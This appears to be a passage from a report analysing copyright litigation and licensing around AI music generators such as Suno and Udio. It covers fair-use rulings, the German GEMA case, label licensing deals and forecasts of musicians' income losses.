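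The appeals judges instead considered whether ROSS had taken more than it needed, and found that it had. ROSS said it had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, Brinsa reports. The judges replied that each headnote is a complete work. ROSS's percentage comes to about 22,000 headnotes, ten times the 2,243 the ruling covers, so ROSS must have been counting others too. Bibas's approach would favour Suno if its songs contain no recognisable piece of a label's recording, but the appeals court's approach would require Suno to justify copying the recordings at all.

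### Three kinds of market harm

The labels could claim market harm from copies that replace a recording, from licence fees that Suno didn't pay, or from market dilution.

The most familiar kind of market harm is a copy replacing the original. If Suno gave users something close to Cash's recording for free, some of them wouldn't stream the original. Chhabria found little risk of this in *Kadrey*, because Llama couldn't reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books. The labels don't currently claim that Suno's songs infringe their recordings, so this isn't their main argument.

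Lost licence fees are harder to assess because the argument for counting them can be circular. An unpaid use costs the owner a fee only if the owner was entitled to one, which is what a fair use case has to decide. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training for this reason. Bibas did count harm to a potential market for AI training data. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) quotes and criticises that passage of his opinion.

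In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case about song lyrics, Judge Eumi Lee rejected the publishers' claim that lost licensing had caused them irreparable harm. She said the publishers wanted her to define a market for training licences while fair use "remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025). She was deciding on a request for an immediate ban, so her final ruling could still differ.

The argument about lost licensing fees is less circular for music than for books because record companies already license music to AI companies, including Suno. Courts have been more willing to count lost fees when a working market exists. But Warner and Universal signed their deals with Suno and Udio while suing them, so the prices probably include something for dropping the lawsuits. Most of the deals also came after Suno trained its early models, so Suno could argue that no established market existed when it copied the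 recordings.

Market dilution is the argument that large numbers of AI works can harm the market for human works even if none of them copies anything. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office gave the example of romance novels. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written novels that the model trained on. The Office said AI works can also dilute royalty pools and make human works harder to find. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory" but argued that section 107 covers any effect on a work's market.

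Chhabria adopted a similar argument in *Kadrey* the next month. He thought dilution would often decide cases in favour of copyright owners, because a generator lets one person produce countless competing works with little effort. He expected it to hurt ordinary romance and spy novels more than books by famous authors, although it might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. Meta won because the 13 authors suing it had barely raised the argument and offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Chhabria's remarks on dilution were therefore not necessary to the result, and other courts can ignore them.

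Alsup had rejected the argument in *Bartz* two days earlier. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books, and he reasoned that copyright law doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because no schoolchild could produce the millions of books that an AI model can.

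Earlier cases support both judges. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a parody causes no relevant harm if it destroys demand for a song by ridiculing it, but can cause such harm if it satisfies that demand itself. AI songs harm human music, if at all, by satisfying demand for music, so the ruling helps the labels.

The Google Books ruling helps Suno. A student who finds a historical date in a search result may no longer buy the book it came from, but the court didn't count that lost sale because nobody owns the date. Suno can argue that nobody owns the sound of a steel guitar or the structure of a country song either. This is a strong answer to the dilution argument, and section 114(b) makes it stronger for recordings than for books. But neither precedent involved anything close to the number of works AI now produces, so a judge could reasonably rule for either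 side.

The table compares the rulings on market harm.

| Ruling | Material copied | Finding on market harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ROSS*, trial court, February 2025 | Westlaw headnotes | ROSS meant to replace Westlaw and hurt a potential market for training data | Not fair use |
| *Bartz*, June 2025 | Books | Neither lost training fees nor competition from new works counts | Training was fair use |
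| *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Books | Dilution can count, but the authors didn't show it | Training was fair use |
| *ROSS*, appeal, September 2026 | Westlaw headnotes | ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market | Not fair use |

A lack of evidence hurt the defendant in one case and the plaintiffs in another. ROSS lost the fourth factor in the trial court partly because it hadn't shown that its product wasn't a substitute, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). In *Kadrey*, Meta submitted an expert's analysis that found no effect on book sales, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it. Suno carries the overall burden of proving fair use, but the labels would take a large risk by relying on that.

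### What upload counts could prove

Deezer's 90,000 AI songs a day are good evidence that people can produce music on the scale Chhabria had in mind. To show market harm, the labels would also need evidence that people play the songs, that those plays replace plays of the labels' recordings, and that the unlicensed training is responsible.

AI songs seem to have little effect on streaming income at present, because genuine plays of them probably make up less than 1% of all plays. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court referred to a "substantially adverse impact" on the potential market, and a loss of less than 1% would be hard to describe that way.

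The labels can reply that courts also consider what would happen if the defendant's practice became widespread, so Suno can't simply disregard songs from other generators trained in the same way. It also can't consider only current listening, because the statute refers to the potential market. Rising upload counts could support a forecast that listening will grow, especially as some people like AI songs as much as human-made ones in blind tests. But Deezer's listening figures are too imprecise to show whether genuine plays have grown along with uploads.

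Upload counts are more relevant to the Copyright Office's concern that people will struggle to find human works. An unknown singer whose first song arrives on Deezer along with 90,000 AI songs may have a harder time getting noticed. But Deezer reduces this problem by not recommending AI songs, and the labels' famous recordings are unlikely to get lost. If Chhabria is right that dilution mainly hurts lesser-known creators, independent musicians may have a better dilution claim than Universal or Sony.

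Suno could also argue that the flood of AI-generated songs would have come even without training on unlicensed recordings. Its v6 models could provide a test. If v6 doesn't depend on unlicensed recordings, and people upload and play as many v6 songs as songs from earlier versions, then the unlicensed copying can't explain much of the harm. The labels dispute the first condition, so the test works only if the court sides with Suno on it.

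### Why rulings about books may not apply to recordings

People use language models such as Claude to write code or answer emails, and few of them would otherwise have bought a novel. Suno generates songs, so the labels can more easily argue that it competes with its training material. Music Business Worldwide notes that Alsup called Anthropic's use "spectacularly" transformative because Claude's output didn't resemble the authors' books.

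The way musicians earn money also matters, because any paid play of an AI song reduces what other recordings earn from a shared royalty pool. By contrast, a reader who buys an AI romance novel may still buy a human-written one, and an AI novel that nobody buys takes nothing from other authors. The labels can therefore calculate a loss more easily than most authors can, though a precise calculation would also show that the loss is currently small.

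Another difference favours Suno. Novelists can sue over imitations that copy too much of their plot or characters, but section 114(b) lets people imitate a recording as closely as they like. A court could therefore find, without contradicting itself, that training on music is less transformative than training on books and that the harm from the resulting songs counts for less.

### The lyrics case against Anthropic

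The next major US ruling involving music may come in *Concord v. Anthropic*. Universal, Concord and ABKCO, acting as music publishers, say Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers. In March 2026 they asked Judge Lee to rule without a trial that neither is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). In April Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling, arguing that training on the lyrics is fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

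Anthropic also says it has no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers replied in August that this claim defeats its defence, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). The Third Circuit accepted a similar argument against ROSS six weeks later. The publishers' reply is clever but not conclusive, because a model may need a great variety of text without needing any particular part of it. Suno could say the same about recordings.

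The hearing, originally set for 15 July, took place on 21 October. Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics by AI might also be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Because her tone changed, neither hearing is a good basis for predicting the ruling.

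On 4 November a California federal judge dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

The record industry clearly expects *Concord* to matter. The Recording Industry Association of America, which organised the labels' suits against Suno and Udio, joined other music groups in a proposed brief supporting the publishers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

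If the publishers beat Anthropic on training, Suno will have trouble explaining why a song generator deserves better treatment than a general chatbot. A win for Anthropic would help Suno less than a loss would hurt it, because the labels could still argue that Suno's songs compete much more directly with their recordings. In March 2026, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World also listed cases against OpenAI and Nvidia as due for fair use rulings before Suno's. Judge Saylor may therefore have several new decisions to consider before he rules.

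### How companies obtained the copies

A company can have a lawful reason for using a work and still get its copy unlawfully. Alsup therefore considered Anthropic's training separately from its book collection. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that he allowed the company to scan books it had bought and keep the scans in a permanent digital library, but not to stock the library with pirated copies. BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library".

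According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Anthropic settled the claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026. It covered roughly 500,000 books, at about $3,000 each. At the same price, the 60,202 recordings in the labels' second suit would cost Suno about $181 million. The comparison is rough because the labels might demand more, and because Suno took its audio from YouTube, where rights holders often post music themselves, rather than from a pirate library.

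Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training. If Saylor follows Chhabria, the source of Suno's recordings will matter less to fair use. Under Alsup's approach, the labels could lose on training and still win on how Suno acquired the recordings.

The labels' stream-ripping claim rests on a separate rule, section 1201 of the Copyright Act. A technical measure counts as an access control under this rule only if reaching the work requires "information, or a process or a treatment", applied with the copyright owner's authority. YouTube's rolling cipher might qualify, because a browser has to run a process to find the media file. Suno's best answer is that YouTube gives this process to every visitor.

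It is unclear whether fair use can excuse bypassing an access control. Section 1201 preserves fair use as a defence to infringement, but the labels say the bypassing is a separate violation.

Appeals courts have disagreed about whether bypassing a technical protection must be connected to copyright infringement to be unlawful. The Federal Circuit required that connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door openers. The Ninth Circuit did not require it in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. A fair use victory on training might therefore also defeat the stream-ripping claim against Suno under *Chamberlain*, but it would not under *MDY*.

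### Germany and Denmark

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued Suno in Munich in January 2025. The case concerned six well-known songs: "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

GEMA had tested the generator by entering each song's lyrics, its title and a musical style, according to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). It gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA argued that if the generator still produced a recognisable tune, the model must have memorised it. This is a fairly strong inference for a distinctive melody, although lyrics suggest some of a song's rhythm.

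The court agreed that the model stored the songs and held that this infringed the right to reproduce them. It also held that Suno infringed the right to make the songs available to the public by giving them to users in the generator's outputs. It ordered Suno to stop using the works without consent, provide information and pay damages. The final amount of damages had not yet been decided, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026).

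Suno had argued that the model contains only mathematical patterns and that GEMA's own prompts were mainly responsible for the results. It also denied that the songs were recognisable in the outputs or protected by copyright. But a computer can store a song without visible notes or sound waves. An MP3 file, for example, is just a set of numbers until software decodes it. It is difficult to tell how much of a song comes from the model and how much from the prompt, but it was easier here because the prompts contained no musical instructions.

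Suno also argued that US fair use covered the training and that a German court had no jurisdiction to assess it. Under German law, it relied partly on an exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. German courts apply a list of specific exceptions rather than weighing four general factors, as US courts do for fair use. GEMA could therefore win by showing that the model had stored and reproduced six songs, without showing that AI songs were flooding the market or that any songwriter had lost income.

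The labels can't easily copy GEMA's approach in the US. GEMA sued over compositions, and a new recording can infringe a composition by using its melody. The labels are suing over recordings, and under section 114(b) a new recording of the same melody doesn't infringe the rights in the original recording. Music publishers such as Reservoir can more easily use GEMA's kind of evidence. Even for them, proof that the model memorised six famous songs is weak evidence that it memorised most of the tens of millions of recordings Suno used, because models mainly memorise what appears often in their training data.

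The Munich judgment was not final when the court issued it, so an appeal could still change the result. GEMA had also won a case against OpenAI in the same court in November 2025, and that ruling was under appeal in July 2026. The songwriters' society Koda has also sued Suno for copyright infringement in Denmark.

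## Licensing deals, revenues and forecasts of musicians' losses

Universal and Warner have sold AI companies permission to use their music, so a company can pay to train a song generator legally. But the prices are secret, and it is unclear how much of the money reaches musicians. The most quoted forecast puts 24% of songwriters' and composers' income at risk by 2028, or about €4 billion in that year alone. It relies on estimates from people with a stake in the result, and AI songs' share of streaming is so far well below what the forecasters expected. The big record companies' revenues are still rising, although composers of background music could be losing work without those figures showing it.

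### The main deals

The companies have not disclosed the payments in any of these five deals.

| Deal | Announced | What the label licensed | Artists' choice | Can songs leave the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | 30 October 2025 | Recordings and compositions | Opt-in | No |
| Warner and Udio | 19 November 2025 | Recordings and compositions | Warner's general policy is opt-in for voices, likenesses and compositions | No |
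| Warner and Suno | 25 November 2025 | Music for training, plus voices, likenesses and compositions | Opt-in for voices, likenesses and compositions | Yes, for paying users, up to a monthly limit |
| Universal and Spotify | 21 May 2026 | Recordings and compositions, for covers and remixes | Participating artists only | Any Spotify user can play them, with no announced way to export them |
| Universal and ElevenLabs | 10 September 2026 | Music for remixes, mashups and new versions | Opt-in | Not announced |

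Universal Music Group (2025) called its settlement with Udio "compensatory", which suggests that Udio paid for its past copying. Under separate licences for future use, Universal's artists can opt in and earn money both from training and from the songs that users generate with their work, according to Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*. The length of the agreement is secret, according to *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal*.

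Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reports that Warner's settlement with Udio also covers recordings and publishing. In 2026 Udio added licences from Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the music publisher Kobalt, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* (2026).

Warner also sold Suno the concert-listing service Songkick when the two companies settled, according to Warner Music Group (2025). Suno has since made deals with the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Believe had blocked the distribution of Suno songs as recently as April 2026.

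Universal's two 2026 deals, with Spotify and the AI audio company ElevenLabs, are for tools that let fans alter existing songs. Spotify will sell its tool as a paid extra for Premium subscribers. It announced no price or launch date in May, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal*. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Der KI-Round-up* that Spotify was still building the tool in early December. ElevenLabs will keep its remix platform separate from its existing song generator. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* reports that only artists who opt in will take part.

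Sony has not settled with Suno or Udio, but Briefly's *Warner Music Group partners with Suno to offer AI likenesses* reports that it has licensed the AI music service Klay, as have Universal and Warner. Sony also has an AI partnership with Spotify, although Spotify hasn't said whether Sony is discussing the remix tool, according to Information Age's *Spotify launches AI remix era*. In September 2026, five days after filing its second suit against Suno, Sony became the first music company to join ARIAM, a coalition on AI policy for the arts and media, according to The News International's *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (2026). Its dispute with Suno and Udio therefore seems to be about consent and terms rather than AI music itself.

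### What the deals reveal about the price of permission

The deals make it hard to argue that nobody could license enough music to build a generator. Suno trained its v6 model partly on music licensed from Warner, but its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that v6 also uses technical lessons and information about users' preferences from earlier models. v6 therefore doesn't clearly show whether licensed music is enough on its own.

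It would be hard to work out a price for training even if the companies published the sums, because Universal's and Warner's agreements with the generators also settle lawsuits and cover the use of voices or compositions in new songs. Warner's deal with Suno also included the sale of a business.

Deals with AI companies that no label has sued would be a better guide to ordinary licensing prices. ElevenLabs may be one such company, and its agreement with Universal is its first with a major label. Smaller deals could also help, such as the one in November 2026 in which the AI company Sonilo agreed to license music for training from Symphonic, a distributor for independent artists. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that the deal promises compensation but leaves questions about royalties, consent and creative control unanswered.

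### Whether songs can leave the service

Universal and Warner accepted different terms on downloads, which affects how many AI songs can reach Deezer. Udio removed its download button after the Universal deal. Its users can no longer upload their songs to streaming services or use them in their own videos, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). Songs that stay on Udio can't take a share of Deezer's royalty pool.

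The change angered many Udio subscribers, and some may have moved to Suno. Restricting one generator does little to reduce uploads while another still allows downloads.

Warner let Suno keep offering downloads, but only to paying users, who get a monthly allowance and can buy more. SiliconANGLE (2025) interpreted this as an attempt to reduce the large number of Suno songs on streaming services. Only a tight limit would do that. Deezer received about 2.7 million AI songs in June 2026 (90,000 a day for 30 days), and Suno has more than two million paying subscribers. Those subscribers could supply all those songs by downloading fewer than two each on average.

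The limits could have more effect if a small number of people upload most of the songs. Someone who wants 10,000 songs a month, as the fraudster Michael Smith did, would probably have to pay for extra downloads. How much this deters them depends on the price. Deezer's latest count doesn't measure the limits' effect, because it is from June, before Suno released its licensed models in September.

### What artists get

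The case for licensing is that it gives artists some income and control now, whereas a lawsuit could leave them with neither. If a court decides that training is fair use, AI companies will have much less reason to pay for licences. Licences can also cover things that a ruling on training wouldn't settle, such as the use of a singer's voice. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, expects growth in "creation-based" revenue, such as income from services where fans remix songs, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026).

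Kyncl told investors in August 2026 that AI licences would "contribute materially" to growth in Warner's subscription streaming revenue in the financial year that began on 1 October, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue* (2026).

Suno's subscriptions were bringing in more than $300 million a year in February 2026, Axios reports. If Suno paid half of that to Warner and nothing to anyone else, Warner would receive about $150 million, or 2% of its annual revenue at its mid-2026 rate. The actual payment is almost certainly smaller unless Suno has grown a great deal since. It could still matter to Warner's growth, because an extra percentage point is significant for a company growing by 10% a year, but it is unlikely to change what most musicians earn.

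The terms are secret, so outsiders can't check how the labels divide the money. Brody told Axios that Suno shares revenue with rights holders but declined to give the financial terms. A label could divide its payment by how often each recording appeared in the training data, by how often users asked for a particular artist, or by ordinary streaming figures. A little-known guitarist with a large catalogue might do well under the first method and earn almost nothing under the other two.

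The opt-ins may also cover less than they seem to. Warner promised artists and songwriters control over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions "in new AI-generated music". That list doesn't include training on their recordings. Brody called opt-in products "phase two" of the partnerships, and by then Suno had already trained v6 on Warner's music. Warner may therefore have licensed recordings for training without asking each artist. Universal's deal with Udio appears to give artists more control over training, since Electronic Groove reports that its opt-in covers training as well as remixing.

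As of early October 2026, no major artist had been announced as a participant in the new services. Stenlund takes this as a sign that worries about artistic integrity are holding the services back. Another possible reason is that Spotify and ElevenLabs hadn't launched their tools yet and may have been saving famous names for the launch. Some less famous artists are taking part. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he lets fans remix his songs on Suno and hopes to make money from it.

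### The musicians' union's suit

In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union of instrumentalists in the US and Canada, sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlements. The union alleges that the labels licensed its members' work for AI training without consent and kept the settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

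Session musicians are in a weaker position than the stars they accompany. A guitarist hired for a singer's record usually receives a session fee and doesn't own the recording. The labels promised opt-ins to "artists and songwriters", but it is unclear whether that includes hired guitarists. A generator trained on the recording can still learn as much about how a guitar sounds as about the singer's voice.

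Warner and Universal could argue that they own the recordings and can license them as they like. The union's best answer is probably its contracts, which have long required extra payments when a label reuses a recording, such as in a film. If training is a new use of that kind, the labels may owe money even though they own the copyright. A court might also treat payment for past copying differently from income from a new licence.

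The union's suit is awkward for the labels because they present licensing as the way to get musicians paid. It doesn't directly affect whether Suno infringed copyright, because whether Suno needed permission doesn't depend on who should have received the fee. But if the union wins, a licence from a label will no longer be good evidence that the musicians on the recording were paid.

### The forecast that 24% of income is at risk

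The most quoted estimate of musicians' losses comes from CISAC's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual*. CISAC is an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters, composers and other authors. It commissioned the study from the consulting firm PMP Strategy, which finished it in November 2024.

PMP Strategy first estimated how much these societies would collect for music if generative AI didn't exist. It expected collections to rise from about €10 billion in 2023 to €16 billion in 2028. It then estimated what share of each type of income AI music would replace by 2028. The shares were 30% for digital services, 22% for television and radio, 22% for live and background music, and 21% for CDs and video. Overall, this came to 24%:

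€16 billion × 0.24 ≈ €3.8 billion.

PMP Strategy rounds this loss for 2028 alone to €4 billion. The total for the five years to 2028 is €10 billion.

The forecast 24% loss is measured against the €16 billion that authors would be expected to earn in 2028 without AI. They would still receive about €12.2 billion that year, about 22% more than in 2023 before adjusting for inflation. Their income would grow by about 4% a year instead of 10%.

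The €4 billion estimate also depends on how fast authors' income would have grown without AI. At 6% a year, collections would reach only about €13.4 billion in 2028, and a 24% loss would be €3.2 billion.

The estimates of how much income AI would replace are the weakest part of the study. PMP Strategy based them on interviews and workshops with industry experts and collecting societies in the summer of 2024, not on measured losses. It interviewed about 50 people across music and film, including some from technology companies, and checked its assumptions with CISAC's own team. The estimates are informed guesses that could still be right, but most of the people making them had reason to guess high. The collecting societies are CISAC's members and want stricter rules for AI companies, and CISAC's director general said it had commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works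 bring to Gen AI companies" (CISAC, *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*, 2024).

PMP Strategy assumed that AI music would replace human music worth about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025 and 18% in 2028. Genuine plays of AI songs were probably below 1% of all plays on Deezer in 2025, and Apple's figure was similarly low. Under a shared pool, the share of plays is close enough to the share of revenue to show that the 2025 forecast was several times too high. The share would have to grow at least eighteenfold to reach 18% in 2028.

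PMP Strategy expected AI music to do well because many people listen passively. It classified 41 of Spotify's 100 most followed playlists as mood or functional playlists, such as "Morning Coffee" and "Beast Mode". But people who want workout music may still want songs they know, and follower counts don't measure how many followers would accept unknown AI tracks instead.

However, streaming figures can test only part of the forecast. PMP Strategy attributed about €0.9 billion of the 2028 loss to music streaming, less than a quarter of the total. Most of the rest comes from music in social media videos, television, games and public places. Few of those uses would appear in Deezer's or Apple's figures, so AI could be replacing a lot of human music in those settings even if hardly anyone chooses to stream AI songs.

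For music, the forecast covers only what collecting societies pay to authors. It leaves out performers' income from recordings and the labels' own revenue, so Universal and Sony can't use the 24% to estimate their losses on recordings. PMP Strategy also assumed that the rules on AI would stay as they were in 2024, so it didn't count the new licence income from deals like those with Suno and Udio.

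PMP Strategy's forecast for AI companies looks more realistic so far. It expected providers of AI music tools to earn about €0.1 billion in 2023 and €4 billion in 2028, roughly doubling each year. At that rate, they would earn about €0.4 billion in 2025 and €0.9 billion in 2026. Suno alone was earning at a rate of about €260 million a year in February 2026. People seem more willing to pay to make AI songs than to spend time listening to other people's.

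### What company revenues show

Universal's revenue rose 9% in 2025, according to Music Week's *Universal Music Group revenue up 9% in 2025*. It rose 13.3% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music Group generated $3.83bn in Q2* (2026). Music publishing accounted for €616 million of Universal's revenue that quarter. Warner's revenue grew 9.3% in the same quarter, to $1.86 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG calendar Q2* (2026).

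Given these figures, AI songs are unlikely to be doing serious damage to the largest record companies yet. Both companies kept growing while AI deliveries to Deezer rose ninefold. Growing this fast should have been harder if each new AI song had taken even a modest number of plays from the labels' recordings.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because revenue can grow without any increase in listening. Warner attributed its 11% rise in subscription streaming revenue that quarter partly to increases in the minimum that streaming services must pay it per subscriber. A higher minimum could hide a small loss of plays to AI songs. The labels could also argue that they would have grown faster without AI, and company accounts can't rule that out.

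Universal's and Warner's results do not represent the whole industry. The two companies could grow by taking business from smaller labels, and their famous recordings are probably the hardest to replace with AI songs.

Universal's "licence and other" revenue rose 34.9% in the second quarter of 2026, to €379 million. Universal attributed the increase mainly to films, television and live events, along with licensing in general. Some of the growth could in principle come from AI licences, but the increase is not a measure of income from AI companies.

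Suno's figures don't measure musicians' losses either. Its revenue is roughly $150 a year per paying subscriber, mostly from people who want to make songs. Some of them might otherwise have hired a musician or bought recording software, but others would have spent the money on something unrelated to music. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026, about 18 times its annualized revenue in February. That valuation reflects their expectations of Suno's earnings, which may be wrong.

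### Losses that rising totals can hide

A music market's total revenue can grow while one group of musicians loses income. Suppose a market is worth €100 million a year, of which €5 million goes to composers of background music. If the market grows to €109 million while those composers lose half their income, they earn €2.5 million less, and everyone else's income rises from €95 million to €106.5 million.

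Background composers are especially exposed to AI because their customers care about price and mood. A television producer might need two minutes of calm piano for a cooking programme, and viewers rarely ask who wrote it. Music libraries license ready-made tracks for such uses, and PMP Strategy expected AI to account for around 60% of their revenue by 2028. That figure is also a guess, but the reasoning is sounder than for streaming because the customers are businesses trying to cut costs, and they don't need fans to like a track.

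Losses from missed commissions are also more concentrated than losses from streaming. If AI songs take €12,000 from a streaming service's royalty pool, thousands of musicians each lose a tiny amount. A composer who earns €30,000 a year from 100 commissions at €300 each would lose €12,000 alone if 40 of those customers used a generator instead.

Deezer's counts and the big labels' accounts would show little of this. A generated track can be used in an advertisement or a shop's playlist without reaching a streaming service, and the composer it replaced may never have had a contract with a label. The company behind The American Dollar says in its lawsuit that Suno nearly wiped out its licensing income, which could be true even though Universal's revenue is rising.
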